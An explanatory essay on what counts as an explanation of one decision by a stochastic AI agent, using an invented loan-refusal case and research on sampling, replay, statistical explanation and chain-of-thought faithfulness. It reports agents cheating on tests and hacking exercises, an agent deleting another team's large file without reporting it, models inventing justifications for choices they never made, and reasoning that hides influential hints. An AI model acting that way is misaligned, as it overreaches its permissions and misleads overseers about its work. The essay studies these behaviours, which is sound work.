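# What counts as an adequate explanation of one decision by a stochastic agent

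## How the same agent can decide differently from the same starting point

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task by reading information, calling software tools and acting on the results. Most AI agents are stochastic, which means that identical inputs can lead to different actions. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. A run is one complete episode, from the input to the final action. Engineers often find out why a program did something by running it again and watching. But a stochastic agent may make the opposite decision on the second run, and it is unclear what an explanation of the first decision should then contain.

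We use an invented example throughout. A lender has an agent decide on small loans. The agent reads one application 100 times, each time from the same starting point, and refuses it in 30 runs and approves it in 70. The applicant received one of the refusals. A real lender would run the agent once and send the letter, but the other 99 runs show what else could have happened to her.

Real agents do split like this, though how often depends heavily on the case. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports five runs of one prompt on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, all on the same day. Two runs reached opposite labels and the other three answered "Cannot determine". In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran a small open model 100 times on each of a set of prompts asking whether to interview a job candidate. On eight prompts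 they selected for their mixed answers, the model answered yes in 46 percent of runs on average. Because of that selection, the figure is weak evidence of how common mixed answers are.

At the other extreme, *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 32 constructed financial cases in 960 runs, and 959 gave the usual verdict for the case. In the remaining run, the model referred a clear credit approval on the basis of a single delinquency. One should therefore not expect 30 refusals in 100 from a strong model with an easy file, but that rate is plausible for a borderline file.

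### From an application to an action

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the working cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a lending agent could work the same way. The surrounding program first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, some facts about the environment, and the user's request. It turns this text into tokens, the numbered words and word fragments of the model's vocabulary. The model then produces new tokens that form either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as one to fetch a credit report. The program carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt, and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls before a final message ends the cycle. In the lending case, the most important tool call is the one that enters "refused" in the lender's system.

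Each new prompt begins with the whole of the old one, unless the program has had to condense a very long history. Whatever the model wrote early on therefore stays in its input to the end. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, write the probability of a stretch of reasoning, given a query Q, as a product over its tokens c:

p(c₁…cₙ | Q) = p(c₁ | Q) × p(c₂ | Q, c₁) × … × p(cₙ | Q, c₁…cₙ₋₁)

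Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, so drawing one different token changes the probabilities of all the tokens after it.

A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose the lending agent has just written "The applicant's income is", and the model assigns "growing" a probability of 60 percent and "irregular" 40 percent. At temperature 1, the draw uses those probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature T above zero, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 0.5 widens the gap to about 69 percent against 31, and a temperature of 2 narrows it to about 55 against 45. At temperature zero, the program skips the draw and always takes the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding.

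The effect extends to final answers. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues stopped runs of 16 open models at regular intervals and generated 16 continuations from each stopping point to see which answers the model could still reach. At higher temperatures, more answers remained possible and the model took longer to settle permanently on one. Accuracy rose in some models and fell in others.

### How one early draw changes the ending

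In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) describe a model that is asked who the British head of state is and begins its answer with "The current year is". If the next token is 2021, the answer will be Queen Elizabeth; if it is 2024, King Charles. To find such forks, they took one response from GPT-3.5, swapped in each likely alternative at every token, and generated many endings from there. In one trivia question, the correct answer remained the most likely until the 34th token, where the probability shifted sharply to a wrong one. Some forks occurred at words that carry meaning, as the year does, and others at punctuation marks or at a choice between "that" and "who".

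GPT-3.5 is an old model, but *Forking Fast* (2026), a follow-up, describes the same pattern of stable stretches broken by sharp changes, sometimes after a single token. It also notes that a real fork is hard to tell from sampling noise when there are few samples.

Suppose the lending agent writes "irregular" in 40 of the 100 runs, then looks up the applicant's worst month, and refuses in 28 of them. In the other 60 runs it writes "growing" and refuses only twice. The chance of refusal is 30 percent at the start and 70 percent after the agent writes "irregular". It may be close to 100 percent by the time the agent writes "refused", since, as Bigelow and colleagues point out, the text already written largely determines the last few tokens. Somebody who checked only the probability of that final word would conclude that the agent had been sure all along. At temperature zero the agent would write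 "growing" every time, so most or all of the refusals would probably disappear without any change to the applicant's file.

The 2 refusals among the 60 show that an early fork does not determine every outcome. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use the term "stochastic miss" for a run that ends in a wrong answer even though the right one was still the most likely at the last point they measured.

Early random draws matter more when an agent calls tools, because a different call brings different information into the prompt. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times on each of 19 tasks, at temperature 1 and with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. When two runs diverged, 60 percent of the time it was within the first two steps. Runs were less consistent on ambiguous tasks, where the details that the agent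 passed to its tools overlapped by 0.52 (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.72 on well-specified tasks.

Much of this variation is harmless. In Yagubyan's runs, a different sequence of tools predicted failure, but different search phrases or date formats did not. When Han ran ten small-model agents in a chain, the recorded text differed between repetitions in all 32 cases, but the verdict differed in only 25. Two runs with different text may therefore contain the same decision, and an inquiry has to find the differences that affected the outcome.

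### Why a stored seed may not bring the run back

Replay and resampling are easy to confuse because both run the agent again. A replay uses the same random draws to reproduce the original run, so the applicant would be refused in the same way. Resampling keeps the run up to a chosen point and generates the rest many times with new draws, which shows what else could have followed. Macar and colleagues do this sentence by sentence, generating 100 new continuations for each sentence in some experiments.

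A computer's random draws come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed produces the same draws. In principle, a lender that stored the prompt, the settings and the seed should be able to recreate any run.

Providers of hosted models promise less than that. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide offers "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to customers who fix the seed and every other setting. According to OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, the numerical configuration behind its models may change a few times a year, and responses can occasionally differ even when it has not changed. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* page warns that longer outputs tend to vary more. Han reports that Anthropic offers no seed for Claude Opus 5 and rejects requests that set the temperature to zero.

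Arithmetic is a further obstacle because computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A language model performs vast numbers of additions for each token, and their order can change with the type of chip, the number of chips, and how many other customers' requests are in the same batch.

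The resulting differences are tiny, but they matter where two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case in which one configuration gave "know" 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while another gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. Greedy decoding picks "know" in the first configuration and "have" in the second. Sampling with the same seed can also pick different words. If the seed yields the random number 0.48, and the program assigns "know" the interval from zero up to its probability, the program picks "know" in the first configuration but not in the second.

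Thinking Machines generated 1,000 answers to one prompt at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Richard Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Yuan and colleagues, also using temperature zero, tried twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, and one reasoning model's score on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

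The two teams differ on the mechanism. Yuan and colleagues point to the order in which parallel threads do their work. Thinking Machines found that a model's computation repeats exactly when the whole batch is the same, and attributes the variation to changes in server load. Their evidence is strong, because all 1,000 answers were identical once they had rewritten the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition. In a separate speed test, their best version took 42 seconds, against 26 for the standard software. Different types of chip still produce different results, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes fixing the order of additions there too. So exact replay is feasible for a lender that runs its own model and accepts the slower speed, but a lender that rents one has no control over the load at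 the time of the refusal, and probably no record of it.

Even perfectly reproducible arithmetic would not let an auditor rerun a decision if the original model were no longer available. Han put the same 32 cases to four successive Claude Opus releases spanning 185 days. The usual verdicts stayed the same through the second release. In each of the third and fourth, 3 of the 32 changed, always in the more cautious direction. These two releases changed different cases, so an auditor cannot infer from a steady overall rate which old decisions the new model would no longer reach.

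The agent's surroundings change too. If the credit bureau has updated the applicant's file since the refusal, the same tool call puts different text into the prompt, and the model then samples from different probabilities even with the same seed. Yagubyan used simulated tools to rule this out. The records a lender would have to keep to get round these problems are a matter for oversight.

If the replay works anyway, it reproduces the refusal word for word. The lender then knows for certain that the agent produced the refusal, but not why. Han makes the same point about money-laundering alerts, where a bank might rerun its agents perfectly and still not establish why they escalated a case.

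### Three questions in "why did it do that?"

The applicant wants to know why the agent refused her rather than approving her, which is a contrastive question ("why this and not that?"). She will expect the answer to mention her income, debts or payment history, preferably something she can dispute or improve. But her file was the same in the 70 runs that approved her. Facts about the file may explain why refusal was a real possibility, but they cannot by themselves explain why this run refused her when others approved her.

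An investigator, such as an auditor the lender has called in after a complaint, asks about that difference between runs. With the model, the file and the surroundings held fixed, the difference must come from the random draws, or from small numerical differences that act like draws. The explanation may be only that the agent wrote "irregular" instead of "growing". An investigator can use that to look for the same word choice in other refusals, but the applicant would probably find it insulting.

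A regulator is less interested in either run than in why the agent is disposed to refuse applications like this one at all, and whether a lender should use an agent with that disposition. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) describes a hypothetical bank that has to show its regulators that identical customer profiles produce identical decisions. By that standard, the 30 to 70 split is itself the fault, however good the reasons in any one letter. But consistency is not enough, because an agent can fail the same way every time, as *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes. When Han chained forty small-model agents together, their verdicts were steadier than those of a chain of five, partly because the forty escalated all eight money-laundering cases, including some that a single agent would have cleared.

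In practice the roles overlap. An applicant who suspects discrimination is asking the same question as a regulator, and a bank examiner may want to know, six months after a refusal, exactly what caused it. Han concludes that whether an explanation is adequate depends on who is checking it, and that a record good enough for an examiner may not satisfy a rejected applicant.

Four competing kinds of account address these questions. A distributional claim states how often the agent takes a given action in a given situation, such as refusing this application in 30 runs out of 100. The agent's logged reasoning, also called its chain of thought, is the text the model generated on the way to the refusal, though it can leave out things that influenced the result. Resampling restarts the run that ended in refusal from points within it, to find where refusal became likely. A counterfactual test changes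 one feature of the application, such as the reported income, and runs the agent many times to compare how often it refuses.

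## Whether a rate over many runs explains a single outcome

The simplest thing the lender could tell the applicant is that, given her file, the agent refuses in about 30 runs out of 100. Anyone who can rerun the agent many times can make such a distributional claim, without access to the model's internals or the original run. Most published evidence about how agents behave also takes this form.

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s over whether a figure like this can explain one event, and their disagreement bears directly on her case. But the figure must first be accurate, and 100 runs give a less precise estimate than one might expect.

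### How much 100 runs establish

If the agent's true chance of refusing her were 25 percent, or 35, nobody should be surprised to see 30 refusals in 100. Statisticians express this slack with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 percent of experiments. The textbook version takes the observed rate p and the number of runs n and computes a standard error:

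√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.3 × 0.7/100) ≈ 0.046

If an agent refuses in 30 of 100 runs, a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.96 standard errors in each direction puts its refusal rate between 21 and 39 percent. Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for small samples, gives about 22 to 40 percent. The width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. With 120 refusals in 400 runs, the interval would be about 26 to 35 percent.

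The textbook margin of error fails when the observed rate is zero, because the standard error is then zero too. Suppose the agent approved another file in all 100 runs. If its true chance of refusing that file were p, the probability of 100 approvals would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 percent. So 100 runs without a refusal are still compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 3 percent. At that rate, a lender with 50,000 such applications a year could turn away 1,500 people even though testing produced no refusals. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 runs without a refusal.

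The applicant has only one run, which ended in refusal. From that run, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the refusal rate is 2.5 to 100 percent, so nobody can tell from her letter whether refusal was nearly certain or very unlikely.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and share one underlying chance, but published rates often average over situations where the chance differs. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates are 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, and that Claude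 Opus 5.5's rate is 4.1 percent, with an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

Five repeats are too few to say much about any one variant. An agent that cheats on it 30 percent of the time still has a 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, chance of completing all five runs honestly. Very different agents can also have the same average. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4 percent, and so does an agent that cheats in about one run in 25 in every scenario. To explain a cheating run by the first agent, one would look at what is peculiar about that scenario, but for the second agent there may be nothing peculiar to find.

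The count itself can also be wrong, and the confidence interval doesn't account for that. In the British government's tests of hacking skills, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Wilson's formula gives an interval of roughly 11 to 18 percent. But an automated monitor counted the cases, and AISI, the institute that ran the tests, warns in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that the monitor may have missed some and that the rates are therefore lower bounds. Loan refusals are easier to count, since each one is recorded in the lender's system.

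### Which runs count as the same situation

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models once on each of 23 hacking exercises under each of three prompts. Under the baseline prompt, 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. He cites earlier audits of such exercises that found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs.

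Some of that gap may come from the audits using different denominators. In Kouremetis's data, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time but passed honestly only 26.1 percent of the time, so dishonest passes make up 37 percent of all passes and about 15 percent of all runs. The rate also depends on the prompt. With stricter warnings, his measure of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent overall, though four models cheated more. An agent's cheating rate is therefore defined only for a particular prompt and set of runs.

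An agent's neighbors can affect its behavior more than its prompt does. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) placed agents in networks of 256. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others, so a single rate for the whole network would describe neither group.

The loan example has the same problem. The agent refused in 30 percent of all 100 runs, in 70 percent of the 40 where it wrote "irregular", and in about 3 percent of the 60 where it wrote "growing". If the applicant's run was one with "irregular", then both 30 percent and 70 percent are correct rates for groups that include it, and the lender has to decide which to quote.

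Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. In *Statistical Explanation*, Wesley Salmon (1971) proposes solving it by choosing the broadest homogeneous class that contains the case. A class is homogeneous for refusal if no property identifiable without knowing the outcome divides it into parts with different refusal rates. Salmon's example is a man's chance of living another ten years. The class should be defined by his age, his occupation and whether he has lung cancer, because these change the survival rate, but not by his license plate number.

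By this rule, the 100 runs are far from homogeneous. Salmon measures inhomogeneity as four times the variance of the subgroups' rates around the overall rate, on a scale from 0 to 1. If one treats each of the two groups of runs as uniform, the result is:

4 × [0.4 × (0.70 − 0.30)² + 0.6 × (0.03 − 0.30)²] ≈ 0.43

A score of 1 would mean that the overall rate averaged over two groups, one that always produces the outcome and one that never does, as when half the coins in a drawer have two heads and the other half have two tails.

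Salmon also points out that a why-question specifies its own starting class. He gives its form as "Why is this x which is A also B?", and the answer as "Because this x is also C." The applicant and the investigator can both ask why the agent refused her and start from different classes without either being wrong. For the applicant, A is probably the class of all loan applications, and C should be something about her file. For the investigator, A is the class of runs on her file, and C might be the word "irregular".

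### Whether an improbable outcome can have an explanation

The modern debate starts with Carl Hempel, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. Hempel held that to explain an event is to show that it was to be expected. If the laws involved are strict, one deduces the event from the laws and the circumstances, and if they are statistical, the laws and circumstances must make the event highly probable. In his standard example, Jones recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection, and the explanation is that he took penicillin, which clears up nearly all such infections quickly.

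On this view, the applicant's refusal has no explanation, since the agent was more likely to approve her. If the agent refused another applicant's file in 99 runs out of 100, Hempel could explain the 99 refusals but not the one approval. This seems odd, because the same agent read the same file each time.

Hempel might hope to find a narrower description of her case that makes refusal probable. In *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness* (1968), he defends a rule that requires an explanation to use the most specific relevant class that current knowledge allows. With a language model, a description that makes refusal probable is always available. The lender could say that the agent refused after writing all but the last word of a refusal, which would satisfy the demand for high probability but be useless to everyone involved.

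Richard Jeffrey rejected the demand for most chance events. In a passage quoted in Railton's *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (1978), he writes that what one understands is the process, and that "the explanation is the same no matter what the outcome". He made an exception for outcomes so probable that one can treat them as certain. Railton thinks the exception is a mistake. If a wheel of fortune has 99 red stops and one black one, he sees no reason why a stop on red should have a different sort of explanation from a stop on black.

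Jeffrey's explanation of the applicant's refusal would be that the agent decides files like hers by a process that refuses 30 percent of the time. A regulator could use that explanation, but it would be equally true of someone with a similar file who was approved. The applicant could infer from it that applying again with an unchanged file would probably succeed. The lender might be reluctant to tell her this, and whether it could lawfully give chance as its reason is a separate question.

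Salmon's alternative gives her more. He noticed that Hempel's conditions let in explanations that are plainly bad, such as that Jones recovered from his cold within a week because he took vitamin C. Nearly all colds clear up within a week, with or without vitamin C, so the high probability explains nothing. What matters for Salmon is whether a fact changes the probability, and the resulting probability can be low. (In later work, Salmon relates this to a difference over probability itself: Hempel meant the support that premises give to a conclusion, while he meant how often things in fact happen.)

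Suppose a lender's agent refuses an applicant with irregular deposits. If it refuses 8 percent of all applications but 30 percent of those with deposits as irregular as hers, the deposits help explain why it refused her, even though approval was still more likely. The lender can therefore name something in her file as part of the explanation.

Salmon also has a test for misleading correlations, which he calls screening off. A falling barometer is correlated with storms, but once we know that the air pressure has dropped over the whole area, the barometer reading makes no further difference to the chance of a storm. A lender could apply the test to postcodes, though only using features it has recorded. Suppose applicants from one postcode are refused more often. If the difference disappears among applicants with equally irregular deposits, the deposits screen off the postcode. If the difference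 persists, the postcode, or something correlated with it, still matters, and the lender may have a discrimination problem.

Railton himself gives up the idea that an explanation must make its event expectable. His example is a single uranium-238 nucleus that emits an alpha particle within a very short interval, which is extremely improbable and nevertheless happens. Applied to the refusal, his model has four parts:

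1. An account of the mechanism, from which it follows that any run from this starting point has a 30 percent chance of ending in refusal.
2. The fact that her run began from this starting point.
3. The conclusion that her run had a 30 percent chance of ending in refusal.
4. A note that it did end in refusal.

Railton says that such an account explains why the decay "improbably took place, which is how it did." Anyone who asks for more wants a sufficient reason why one possible outcome occurred rather than another, and no such reason exists if the process really is a matter of chance.

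The count of 30 refusals is only evidence for the first part. Engineers know exactly how the program draws a token once the model has assigned the probabilities, but they cannot yet work out from the model's internal numbers why it gave "irregular" a 40 percent probability on this file. By Railton's standard, the lender has a sketch of an explanation.

He also requires the stated chance to be true of the individual case, and this requirement is the main problem for explanations that cite averages. He imagines that uranium-238 nuclei come in two hidden types with different decay rates. The old law would still predict large samples correctly, but it would be false of every nucleus. In the same way, if an agent always cheats in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others, no run had a 4 percent chance of cheating.

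Railton sets a stricter condition that nearly all AI agents fail to meet. He limits his model to processes that are truly random, and writes that "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance." The refusal was certain given the seed, the prompt and the exact arithmetic, so on Railton's terms it never had a 30 percent chance.

Salmon is more lenient. He calls a class practically homogeneous when further detail would predict the outcome but is too much trouble to obtain, as with the exact motion of a tossed coin. His view seems better for agents. The random seed has nothing to do with the applicant's finances, and even if the lender could recover it, telling the applicant its value would help her no more than telling her the decision was due to chance.

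### Why refusal and not approval

David Lewis set a lower standard in his 1986 essay *Causal Explanation*, where explaining any event means giving some information about its causal history. The applicant's deposits, the lender's standing instructions and the word "irregular" are all part of the causal history of the refusal, so mentioning any of them partly explains it. The rate alone also counts as an explanation, but it gives little information beyond the fact that a chance process was involved.

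Lewis is much stricter about contrastive questions, which ask why one thing happened rather than another. On his view, an answer has to cite something in the history of the actual event that would have been absent from the history of the alternative. In a chance process, the two histories are the same until the outcome. He therefore denies that anyone can explain why such a process had one outcome rather than another, though he accepts that chance events have explanations.

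Lewis seems to be right about the draw between "irregular" and "growing", since the file, the prompt and the probabilities would all have been the same if the draw had gone the other way. But the refusal came later, after the two possible runs had diverged. The word "irregular" appears in 28 of the 30 refusals and only 12 of the 70 approvals, so an investigator can cite it as part of the reason why a run ended in refusal rather than approval, but can't explain why the agent wrote that word.

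Christopher Hitchcock defends contrastive explanation even where chance is involved. His 1999 article *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism* starts from a contrastive question's assumption that one of the two outcomes would occur. Given that assumption, a factor helps to answer the question if it makes the actual outcome more probable, even if it does not guarantee that outcome. Suppose that the agent refused her in 30 of 100 runs, but in only 5 of 100 when her file showed steady deposits and was otherwise unchanged. If refusal and approval are the only outcomes, Hitchcock would say that the irregular deposits help to explain why the agent refused her rather than approving her.

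Lewis could correctly answer that the deposits were just as irregular in the 70 runs that approved her, but this matters mainly to someone comparing two runs on the same file. The applicant is more likely to compare herself with people whose files were different, so Hitchcock's standard is more useful to her. An explanation that meets it identifies which feature counted against her, and she can then dispute that feature or try to change it.

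The lender should still give her the rate along with the feature. If it wrote only "irregular income", she would conclude that her income had settled the matter, even though the agent approved applicants with the same income more often than not. The rates of 30 and 5 percent only put bounds on the probability that steady deposits would have prevented the refusal she received.

### Whether statistics alone can support a finding about one case

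In the cases so far, everyone agreed on what happened and disagreed about why. People also use rates to decide what happened. For instance, if agents of a certain kind usually cheat, people might conclude that one of them cheated on a particular job. Legal philosophers have long doubted that statistics alone can justify such a conclusion.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1986 article *Liability and Individualized Evidence* discusses a driver whom a cab forces off the road at night. Red Cab owns six out of ten cabs in town, and Green Cab owns the rest. A civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely than not, and these numbers make it 60% likely that the cab was Red Cab's. Yet most people feel that the court should not make Red Cab pay on this basis alone. Thomson attributes this to a lack of individualized evidence, meaning evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in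 dispute. If a witness says that the cab was red, the cab's color presumably caused the testimony, whereas the companies' market shares have no such connection to this accident.

Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of Gray Swan's tests. A client might receive finished work from an agent that runs on this model, with no record of how the agent did it. If the job resembles the tests, the agent probably cheated, but accusing it would still be premature. A log could change that. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. A log entry for the deletion would be individualized evidence, because the deletion caused the entry.

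In their 2012 article *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher explain the difference through sensitivity. A belief is sensitive when its holder would not have held it if it were false. If the cab had been green, Red Cab's market share would have been the same, and so would a verdict based on it. If the agent had done the client's job honestly, the rate would still be 62.8 percent, but the log would contain no deletion.

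They think courts should value sensitivity because of its effect on incentives, not for its own sake. A person deciding whether to break the law has almost no effect on the statistics about people like them, so if courts convicted on such statistics, that person would have less to gain from obeying.

One reply is that all evidence is ultimately statistical. Frederick Schauer argues along these lines in his 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. Even a court's trust in a witness, he says, rests on the generalization that witnesses in similar conditions are usually right. The force of DNA evidence likewise depends on how rare a profile is. Defenders of sensitivity can fairly answer that, in the ordinary case where the police test one suspect, the laboratory would almost certainly have reported no match if somebody else had left the sample. So the sensitivity account does not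 rule out all statistical evidence, although it leaves open how sensitive a finding must be.

Martin Smith offers a different test in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018). His test is that evidence supports a finding if we would need a special explanation should the finding turn out to be false. If the witness was wrong about the red cab, we would need an explanation such as bad light or a lie. We would not need one if the cab was green despite Red Cab's larger share. In the client's case, Gemini 3.8 Flash being honest this time would need no special explanation, but a log entry for a deletion that never took place would.

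The argument from incentives leads to a different conclusion for agents, because the developer and the company using the agent can change how often it cheats. Kouremetis changed this rate by rewriting the prompt. A regulator that penalizes high rates of cheating therefore gives these companies a reason to lower them, even without a finding about any single run.

The applicant's case involves two sorts of rate. If a lender turns her down because 30 percent of people with irregular deposits default, it judges her by what other people did, as much of ordinary credit scoring does. The 30 refusals in 100 runs concern her own file. A count of 30 would be extraordinarily unlikely if the agent had no tendency to refuse that file, so the count is sensitive evidence of the tendency. But it is poor evidence of how her own refusal came about, because the count would be 30 whether her run was one of the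 28 refusals that followed "irregular" or one of the 2 that followed "growing". Somebody has to read what the agent wrote in that run to tell which it was.

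## The agent's logged reasoning as an account of its decision

In the log of the applicant's run, the agent wrote "irregular" about her income and then looked up her worst month, so hers was one of the 28 refusals that followed that word. But the agent's last lines before the refusal do not mention income. It wrote that it would refuse because she had a short employment history, and the lender's letter gives "short employment history" as the reason.

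The log is about this one run, unlike a rate, and anyone can read it. Researchers often treat such text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought also present it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. How much trust the text deserves depends partly on when the model wrote it.

### What the agent wrote before and after the decision

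A lender might hold three records that look like the agent's reasons: the logged reasoning that the model generates before it acts, a justification requested afterwards, and a rationale that a separate component writes once the action is fixed. The sentence "she has a short employment history" could appear in any of them. It could have helped cause the refusal only if it appeared in the logged reasoning, because that text is part of the model's input before the action.

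In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) describe a system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that deliberately separates the rationale from the decision. A language model draws eight candidate treatments from a grid of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. A numerical model trained on patient outcomes ranks the candidates and picks one. A separately trained language model then writes a rationale for the doctor. It receives the patient's recent measurements and the chosen treatment, but none of the scores that determined the choice.

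This design prevents a fluent argument from influencing the choice of treatment, but it also means that the rationale can't show why the system chose that treatment. Pei and colleagues state that they do not treat the text as an account of the computation. In 1,000 test decisions, however, the rationales cited shock more often when the patient's lactate, a warning sign of shock, was higher. A doctor could therefore use a rationale to check the treatment against the patient's condition, but not to find a fault in the ranking.

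Asking the agent itself may not give a better explanation, even though the same model made the decision. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows why with a guessing game. A user tells a model to choose a number between 1 and 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". Some turns later the user asks for the number, and the model answers 7. If the program runs at temperature zero until the final answer and samples only that answer, repeated games can end in different numbers even though the model processed identical text and was in an identical state each time. The model therefore can't have been holding a 7 in one game and a 3 in another, and the number was set only when the program sampled it.

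The same applies if the lender asks the agent a week later why it refused. The model then processes a transcript that ends in refusal and writes a reason to match. If the transcript had ended in approval, the model would probably have written a reason for approving her.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how easily models justify choices they never made. Fifteen models each picked the better of two replies, and Wu then calmly told them that they had picked the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six in 4 to 33 percent. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 called one reply "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised the same reply as clear and relevant when told that it had preferred it. When the transcript contained the choice but no reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's rate of acceptance rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, and three other models also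 became significantly easier to mislead. So a lender that stores only the outcome and asks for reasons later may get invented ones, and United States lending law has a rule against invented reasons.

The lender could instead ask the agent for an explanation before it decides, but the request can alter the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model for an explanation can change how accurately it answers.

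### Experiments with hints and damaged reasoning

The reasoning an agent logs before an action may have had no effect on that action, or may leave out something that did. Researchers call reasoning faithful to the degree that it describes what influenced the action, and since 2023 they have tested faithfulness by changing either the prompt or the reasoning.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) added features to the prompt that should not have mattered, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these features systematically influenced the models' answers, but that the models never mentioned them in their explanations. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the design as a comparison of similar cases that differ in one feature. If the answers differ and no explanation mentions the feature,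 the explanations have left out a cause.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) generated 100 samples of a model's reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. They cut each sample short after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left. On algebra problems, the model's answer with the full reasoning differed from its answer with none more than 60 percent of the time. On three tests of school science, the two answers differed less than 10 percent of the time.

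The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning, it calculated 6 percent and chose a wrong option. In that case the model's answer clearly depended in part on the written reasoning.

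If corrupting the logged reasoning changes the answer, the model was using that reasoning, but it may have been using other things too. Lanham and colleagues note that passing their tests does not guarantee faithfulness. Suppose the lender tests a stated reason by deleting the sentence about employment and resampling, and the agent then approves the applicant more often. Her postcode might still have contributed to the refusal without appearing in the log.

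In experiments at Anthropic in 2025, Chen and colleagues looked for unmentioned influences of this sort. They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favors answer A or code that appears to mark A as correct. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Young reports that it did in 25 percent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater length is not evidence that the reasoning is candid.

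Young repeated the test on 12 open models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Among the 10,276 cases where a hint had influenced the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. A lender therefore can't use a rate measured on one model as evidence about another.

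A keyword search in the same study found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the influence and then suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most things. Either way, a lender that kept the agent's closing message and discarded the reasoning would lose most of the acknowledgments.

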